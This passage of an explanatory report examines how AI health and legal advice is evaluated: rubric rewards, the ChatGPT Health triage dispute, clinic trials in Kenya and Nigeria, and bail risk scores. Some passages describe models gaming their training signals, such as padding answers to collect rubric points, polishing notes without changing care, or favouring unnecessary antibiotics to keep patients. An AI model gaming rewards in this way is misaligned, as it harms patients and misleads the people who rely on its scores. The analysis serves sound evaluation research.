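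Grouping the criteria helped more. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, so easy points no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group. In the fever example, one group might contain the three criteria about urgency and the other the two about home care and language. The penalty's weight also counts towards the total, which becomes 26 points. The answer that scored 50% would then get 6 of the 26, or 23%. The method can be harsh, because a short reply that only told the parent, in plain language, to see a doctor today would complete neither group and get no points. A version with partial credit for each group did about as well as the strict one.

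Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness well below that of the untrained model, which tended to give cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. Another model, trained to imitate the example answers in the same dataset rather than to maximize a score, did better, reaching 66.3. The problem therefore came less from the medical content than from optimizing a sum of points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a more successful correction, a reward that also includes precision, so that covering more criteria is not enough by itself. In medicine, this raised its model's win rate in comparisons judged without a rubric from 10.6% to 68.0%.

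Most of these experiments used small models, and other models graded the results. The experiments show that the usual method can go wrong, but provide little evidence of how much it has worsened the advice ChatGPT or Claude gives. Adjusting scores for length, as OpenAI now does, removes one reward for padding but would not catch a wrong dose in a short answer.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

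A public dispute in 2026 concerned a much simpler score, the percentage of emergencies that a chatbot recognised. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The earlier remark that current models may still misjudge urgency was based on this test, which is weaker evidence than it seems from the percentage alone.

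The researchers wrote two short patient stories, or vignettes, for each of 30 cases. One included measurements such as blood results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to getting care, and whether the message contained an "anchor", a remark that might sway the answer. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. It also had to state its confidence, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

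In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the headline figure to four of the 60 vignettes, the only ones with D as the sole accepted answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, the danger in the earlier vomiting case. Each was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 (51.6%) were not urgent enough. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of the 33. ChatGPT Health therefore under-triaged asthma in 88% of responses but ketoacidosis in only 16%, so the average of the two is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

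Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using one of the 16 versions of each vignette and four combinations of wording and answer format. For the patient-style wording, a model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the results. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters.

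| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Accurate, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Given the same medical facts, the same models under-triaged in between 17% and 50% of their responses to emergencies, depending on the format. Much of the difference came from converting prose into a letter. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models wrote that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judges, who were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions,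 often chose C. When the models had to reply to the same message with one letter, they chose D every time. In these four cases, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had been scored C.

Over all 60 vignettes, however, the models' accuracy was 3.1 points lower with patient-style messages and free-text answers than with the original format. An earlier version of the paper had suggested the opposite, based on 17 scenarios that the researchers had produced with the help of language models. On those, the models scored 70.1% with natural messages and 63.6% with the exam format. In one asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. After the larger test, the researchers withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage.

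They acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so the advice itself may have changed as well as the way it was expressed. They also tested the underlying kinds of model, not ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the single version they used, so the fair comparison for their 17% is 25%, not 52%.

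### How urgent is urgent enough

Some of the disagreement is about medicine. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six of 15 disputed cases. The doctor also doubted that D was the only defensible answer in the asthma case without measurements, where the patient could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler. Every model tended to choose C for that case, and ChatGPT Health chose it in 15 of 16 responses. One doctor's opinion does not overturn the benchmark, but it means the case that contributed most to the headline has no agreed right answer.

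The right level of urgency also depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, treat this as a separate choice from estimating the risk. Suppose the probability of an emergency is p and a missed emergency is r times as bad as a needless visit. The expected harm is p × r from staying at home and 1 − p from going to hospital, so the patient should go if p × r > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 9% if missing an emergency is ten times as bad.

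In the data from Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, for the probability of an emergency in each vignette. Its estimates separated emergencies from other cases well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Three other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies without that instruction, but they also gave false alarms in 12% to 28% of other cases.

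These results suggest that a model may recognise the danger and still give advice that is too relaxed, because nobody has told it how cautious to be. This is not the full explanation, because even allowing for its low rate of false alarms, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates implied it could. The main analysis also relies on the same four emergency vignettes. When the researchers used a broader definition of an emergency, with 640 responses, stating the harm from each kind of error still helped, but the increase was closer to 30%.

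The dispute makes the 52% figure unusable as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the service is safe. Five of its 32 ketoacidosis responses were not urgent enough, and critics have not accounted for those. Other models were also inconsistent. With the original instructions, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of the symptom-only ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus did so in nine, and it did worse when the message contained an anchor.

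None of these tests let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the recommendations in the model's free-text answers depended on information the model did not yet have, and 37% contained a direct question. They propose a test in which the patient's replies are written in advance. If the model outputs a request for a glucose reading, the test supplies one before requiring a decision.

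## Advice to clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria: when reviewers and outcomes disagree

A health worker with the patient in the room can ask about a skipped insulin dose, take a temperature and press on a painful abdomen. A language model that comments on the health worker's notes therefore has more information than a chatbot that receives only the patient's messages. Researchers tested such a model at clinics in Kenya and Nigeria in 2025. Doctors who read the notes afterwards mostly thought the model had improved care, but follow-up calls to patients showed no clear benefit, and physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

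### Penda Health's 2025 study

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell means the officer can open some advice. A red pop-up means a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still ignore the advice.

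*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic to receive it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 doctors who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors, who did not know about the tool, read the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment, and scored each part from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

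By this measure, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%. The raters often disagreed about individual visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to make a real effect harder to detect, so it is no reason to dismiss the result, but a preference for fuller notes shared by the raters would be a more serious problem.

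By the end of the study, notes were typically about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The difference in length matters especially for history-taking, because a reader who finds no mention of a cough cannot tell whether the officer forgot to ask or forgot to write down the answer.

The measured benefits were larger when models did the grading than when doctors did. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 19% with OpenAI's o3. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, as a possible reason. Officers had already revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, which may have helped the notes score well with another.

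The improvement probably went beyond the writing. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so officers may have used some of the extra time to ask more questions. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than four in ten patients answered.

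### The randomised trial of 2026

A second study at Penda's clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' outcomes as its main measure. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it.

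Interviewers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A treatment failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Two Kenyan family doctors, from a panel of six, reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

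The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and clearly preferred those written with the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool.

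### How the raw rate and the adjusted ratio can disagree

Without adjustment, the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool (102/4,591) than without it (94/4,560), but after adjustment they were 23% lower. Both calculations can be correct because the two groups of officers treated different mixes of patients.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
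|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic, so it shows the benefit.

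The real groups were also uneven because the researchers randomised officers, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. A few busy officers can also sway a raw rate, but the adjusted analysis gives less weight to each extra patient of the same officer. These differences probably explain the reversal, although Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss it.

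The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Because that interval includes no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit. Most of the interval is on the side of lower odds, though, so a modest benefit remains quite possible. The researchers also estimated 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a trial of this size could easily miss a smaller effect.

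Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. With fewer than 200 failures in total, a few among the missing patients could shift the result.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the estimated effect after adjustment, although eight more patients actually had a treatment failure in the tool group than in the comparison group.

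### Two consultations for each patient in Kano

Neither Penda study shows whether a reviewer who had met the patient would have agreed with one who only read the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that could show this. The researchers worked with community health workers with three-year diplomas at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, and included 660 patient visits between January and May 2025.

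Each patient first saw a health worker, who took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. The patient then saw a physician at the same clinic, who started over and provided the treatment. Nobody carried out either version of the health worker's plan, so the study could not affect patients' care or measure their recovery.

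Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one. Until 25 February, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers used only later visits for these ratings. The blinding was imperfect, as physicians who guessed which plan was revised were right 58% of the time, but allowing for their guesses hardly changed the results.

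The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The revised plans had errors only 0.9 percentage points less often, a difference that chance could explain. Missing medication became 2.5 points less common and missing care instructions 2.2 points less common, both from around 40%. But the number of tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

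Three academic physicians then reviewed 59 of the cases, with two physicians reviewing each case. The researchers had picked cases in which the on-site physician considered the original plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The academics did not know which plan was which. They had the on-site physician's notes and the test results but had never met the patients. The table compares the two sets of ratings for the same 59 patients.

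| Effect of the revision, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plan could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plan could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plan is the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

The academics clearly preferred the revised plans. The on-site physicians showed no statistically significant preference, and the estimates for them are rough because there were so few patients. The two groups disagree most clearly in the last row, where they lean in opposite directions.

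Much of it seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. In one example of the model's feedback, a patient with a painful leg joint has a blood pressure of 163/107. The model recommends measuring it again, treating it if it stays high, and taking care with naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

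An academic reviewer may see such advice as a chance to prevent a stroke, while a physician who has talked to the patient may doubt that someone who came about a sore leg will take blood pressure tablets for years. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell from their data which group was right. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the future risk better, or the on-site physicians may have known more about what would work for that patient.

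### What the laboratory tests added

The researchers also wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, within certain age and sex limits, even if the physician had not ordered them. The table shows how many patients tested positive and how many of those patients each plan would have tested.

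| Condition | Positive result | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The model's advice hardly changed how many of these patients the health workers would have found. It led them to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. A urine test cost only about 50 cents, so even that low yield might be worth paying for. The advice slightly reduced unnecessary malaria testing, from 54% of patients to 50%, but the physicians tested only 24%. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

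The physicians were also an imperfect standard, since they would have left 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia untested. However, they saw the extra results before rating the health workers' plans, so they had more information for the ratings than for their own first plans. When the researchers checked whether patients with and without the three conditions would have received the right treatment, the revised plans were not significantly better than the originals.

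### How well health workers filtered the advice

Developers of such tools often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who can reject bad advice. In Kano, the model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort these by how following them would have changed the health worker's plan. 53% would have moved it closer to the physician's plan, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have had no clear effect. Among suggestions about drugs and tests, slightly more led away from the physician's plan than towards it.

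Health workers followed about a third of all the suggestions. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how often they followed each kind.

| Subject of the suggestion | Followed if it led closer to the physician's plan | Followed if it led further away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
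| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Health workers had some success judging suggestions about drugs and advice, but almost none judging those about laboratory tests. A perfect filter would have 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. The comparison treats the physician's plan as correct and counts a trivial suggestion as much as a vital one.

Health workers could also misapply good advice. In one case, the model recommended confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

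The clinicians' visit-by-visit ratings did not reveal these problems. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and had made an error in 0.5%. In a later survey, however, 56% said its feedback sometimes contained errors. They may have reported so few errors earlier because each report required a written explanation. A developer who trained a model on the visit-by-visit ratings would have learned very little about which suggestions were wrong.

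Poor notes explain part of the model's bad advice. When the researchers replaced the health worker's history and examination findings with the physician's, the model's suggestions about drugs and tests that led towards the physician's plan rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and those that led away from it fell from 0.92 to 0.83. These changes are small. The remaining difference between the model's suggestions and the physician's plan came either from the model's reasoning or from facts that were also missing from the physician's notes.

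The model also missed many of the differences that mattered. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides with preliminary figures, reports 3.7 differences per patient between the health worker's original plan and the physician's. The model made relevant suggestions on fewer than 10% of these differences, and health workers acted on the suggestions for only 3% of the differences.

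In the Kenyan trial, the problem seemed to be that officers did not follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%.

But the panel had not met the patients, so it may have missed good reasons for ignoring an alert. Some alerts were also wrong based on the written record. An officer in the earlier Penda study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

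A patient can die if a clinician ignores a correct alert or doesn't see it. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups were unreliable at the time.

OpenAI wrote in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model performance was no longer the limiting factor. The Penda data partly support this. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been due to chance, and rose to 13% after Penda made the tool faster and coached officers to respond to alerts. In Kano, nearly half of the suggestions did not bring the plan closer to the physician's, so better coaching alone would not have been enough there. Models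 have improved greatly since these studies, but a newer model would still have only what the health worker wrote down.

### What a model would learn from these ratings

Suppose an officer sees a child with a cough and writes only "cough for three days". After a prompt from the tool, the officer adds that the child is breathing normally, has a clear chest and is drinking well. The prompt improved the care if it made the officer go back and check these things, but it improved only the note if the officer had already checked them. A reviewer would give the same score in both cases because the text is the same.

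A model trained on such scores would learn to make suggestions that improve the note, whether or not they change what happens to the child. The trial's software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record. A fuller note is useful to the next clinician, but it is a proxy for better care when used as a training label. Rubrics written by doctors have the same weakness when a grader applies them to a written record.

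Labels from people who have examined the patient avoid some of this problem but cost much more. The Kano study required a second consultation for every patient. Even then, one physician's judgment of a plan can still be wrong.

Outcomes are closer than reviewers' judgments to what patients want, but most visits provide little information about the quality of the advice. With a failure rate of 2%, 10,000 visits produce only about 200 failures, and many patients who received a wrong diagnosis recover anyway. A clinic can at least try to phone every patient to learn the outcome, whereas court records lack some outcomes because an earlier decision prevented them.

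Some outcomes are misleading too. In the 2025 Penda study, patients given medication that a reviewer judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate drugs (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A model trained to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

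### Rare outcomes and short follow-up

Defenders of the tool can reply that benefits are hard to detect in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions seen there get better with little treatment. Even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore have only a small effect on average outcomes. Another researcher, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

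A benefit was also hard to detect at Penda. It already audited its officers' work and had used simpler electronic reminders to raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics with weaker systems might gain more. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same buildings, so those with it could have shared its advice, narrowing the difference between the groups.

Fourteen days is too short to measure some of the most important benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he would have gone home. His cold would have cleared up within two weeks, so his case might still have counted as a success.

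This argument is a good reason not to treat the trial as proof that the tool is useless. It is weaker as evidence of a benefit, because some of the steps that lead to long-term benefits did not become more common. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, and chance could explain the difference. The two groups also did not clearly differ in how often they started treatment.

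A longer trial could measure patients' blood pressure after a year. This would also help with the disagreement in Kano by showing whether patients who came about something else had kept taking their tablets. It would need far fewer people than a trial that counted strokes or deaths, because every patient with high blood pressure would contribute a measurement.

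## Learning from court records: bail scores and predicted verdicts

Developers have used court records to build risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and verdict predictors, which estimate how a court will rule. American judges have consulted risk scores for years. Verdict predictors have often looked more accurate than they were, because researchers gave them text that judges wrote after deciding the cases.

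### What a bail score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or demand cash bail, a deposit the defendant can lose by not returning. Defendants who cannot pay often stay in jail.

Courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, which the company does not disclose. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is simpler and more open, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and criminal record to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. A separate formula combines these with local policy to recommend release or cash bail. San Francisco's pretrial service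 carried out 8,134 of these assessments in 2025, according to the Superior Court of California (2026).

Most such tools are older than modern machine learning. In a research review in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that nearly all use traditional statistics, such as a weighted sum of a few facts. Evidence that newer methods predict crime better is mixed, perhaps because a handful of facts about age and past arrests contain few complicated patterns.

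Predicting a defendant's risk was easier to automate than deciding guilt because the same few facts are available for every defendant, and court files later show who returned to court, which provides a label for training. Trials have no standard set of facts, and the record of a verdict doesn't show whether the jury was right, so a model trained on verdicts also learns the juries' mistakes.

Even the bail decision is only partly automated. A judge who sees a score of 5 must still decide how much risk to accept and how to weigh it against the job a defendant may lose by spending three weeks in jail. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes this as using factual predictions about reoffending to reach a normative judgment, or one about what ought to happen.

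Rearrest is also a flawed label, much like the fuller notes in the Kenyan clinics, because it is only a proxy for crime. The police never learn of many crimes, and they are more likely to arrest people in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods for the same conduct. Missed court dates are a better label because they depend less on where the police patrol.

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools did better than guessing but still often gave the higher score to the defendant who did not reoffend.

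### The early studies

The public argument about these scores began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Two years later, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people recruited online, with no legal training, could read a short description of each defendant and predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

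Their result weakened the case for a secret tool with 130 variables, but it was poor evidence about judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which no judge does. In later experiments without that feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The participants also received only relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick these out from police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

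*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with the decisions of judges in New York City. Simulations suggested that using the model could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people facing a serious one.

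A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges. This suggests that some of the judges' error came from inconsistency, since a model that learns the typical decision leaves out much of the variation from case to case.

### Why nobody knows the outcome for jailed defendants

These comparisons are difficult because the records contain outcomes only for the people whom a judge released, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 60 and jails 40. Of the 60 released, 12 miss a court date. A developer can compare a model's predictions with what those 60 people did, but cannot do the same for the other 40, because being in jail left them no opportunity to miss a court date.

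Now suppose the model would also release 60 people, 50 of whom the judge released and 10 of whom the judge jailed. It would jail the other 10 people the judge released, and the records show that 5 of them missed court. That leaves 7 who missed court among the 50 people both would release. Of the 10 people only the model would release, anywhere from 0 to 10 might have missed court, so the model's total is between 7 and 17, compared with 12 for the judge. The records are therefore consistent with the model being much better or much worse than the judge.

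We can estimate how the 10 would have behaved from released defendants with the same age and criminal record, but the estimate can be wrong because the judge may have jailed the 10 for reasons that are not in the data, such as a remark about leaving the state. If 20% of the similar released defendants missed court, the estimate is 2 more missed dates, for a total of 9. But if 6 of the 10 would have disappeared, the total is 13 and the judge did better. Collecting a million similar cases would not settle the question, because the same information would be missing from all of them.

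The problem also arises outside the courts. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could check the repayment records to see whether the model was right. There were no such records when the model would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. This makes a stricter system easier to check than a more lenient one, even if the system is built to be more lenient.

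Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved the problem by using differences between judges. New York's courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose the judge in the example is strict, and a more lenient colleague sees another 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 20 miss court. The researchers can use the model to pick the 20 riskiest of those 80 and imagine jailing them. Court records show which of the people released by either judge missed court. If 11 of the 20 people the model picked did, then only 9 of the remaining 60 did, compared with 12 of the 60 people the strict judge released from a similar group.

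The method cannot show how the 20 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released. To evaluate policies that would release some of them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about that behavior. A judge may also have aims besides preventing missed dates and crime, such as letting a parent keep a job. New York bail decisions suited the study because the law required judges to consider only the defendant's likely conduct. The gains also remained when the researchers accounted for employment and marital status.

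Later work on the same data was more cautious about replacing judges altogether. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Using a model only where those errors occurred improved the results. Whether to use it for every decision depended on how one weighed jailing people against the risk of misconduct.

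Facts outside the data can help or mislead a judge. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, in work also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did not predict future misconduct particularly well.

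### Two tests of fairness

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that then sold COMPAS, reached opposite conclusions partly because they tested fairness differently. ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and asked how many had received a high score. Northpointe looked at people with the same score and asked how many reoffended. A tool can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's, as an invented example shows.

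| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 24 |
| Rated high risk and rearrested | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 20 | 8 |

In both groups, two-thirds of the people rated high risk are rearrested, so a high rating means the same thing in each. The tool also rates 80% of the people who are later rearrested as high risk in both groups. But among people who are not rearrested, it wrongly rates 20 of 50 as high risk in group A (40%) and 8 of 80 in group B (10%).

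This follows from the arithmetic. Let b be the share of a group that is rearrested, c the share of those people whom the tool catches, and v the share of high ratings that prove correct. The share of harmless people whom the tool rates as high risk is then:

false alarm rate = c × (1 − v)/v × b/(1 − b)

If c and v are the same for both groups but b differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the tool never gives a false alarm. Raising group B's false alarm rate to 40% would mean giving a high rating to 32 people who would not be rearrested. Even if the tool caught all 20 future rearrests, only 20 of its 52 high ratings, or 38%, would be correct, so a judge would have to interpret the same rating differently for each group.

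More accurate predictions can make the conflict smaller, but a court must still choose which kind of equality to prefer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Most of this research used a test like Northpointe's. The rearrest figures are also uncertain, because a difference between groups may partly reflect where police make arrests.

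### A randomised trial with judges

A score that predicts well may not improve decisions, because judges can ignore it. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this in what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official deciding on bail received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

Random assignment also avoids part of the selective labels problem. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released without bail. If the half with the score has five fewer people who were released without bail and behaved well, about five more people who would have behaved well must have faced cash bail in that half. Researchers can therefore estimate the change in needless bail without knowing which defendants it affected.

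Kosuke Imai and colleagues published an analysis of interim data in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a slightly updated version of the data. The table, calculated from that paper's published counts, shows how often the judge demanded cash bail.

| The PSA's recommendation | Judge did not receive it | Judge received it |
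|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions moved towards the recommendations, agreeing with them in 75.5% of cases instead of 69.9%. The total number of people facing cash bail hardly changed, and the decisions did not become significantly better at separating people who would misbehave from those who would not.

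In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that 28% of defendants in the half with the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly. The score did affect decisions about risky defendants. Among those who scored 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the official had the score, compared with 58% when the official did not.

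Danser and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave well under one bail decision and badly under another. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime through bail, although it could still have spared harmless people from paying.

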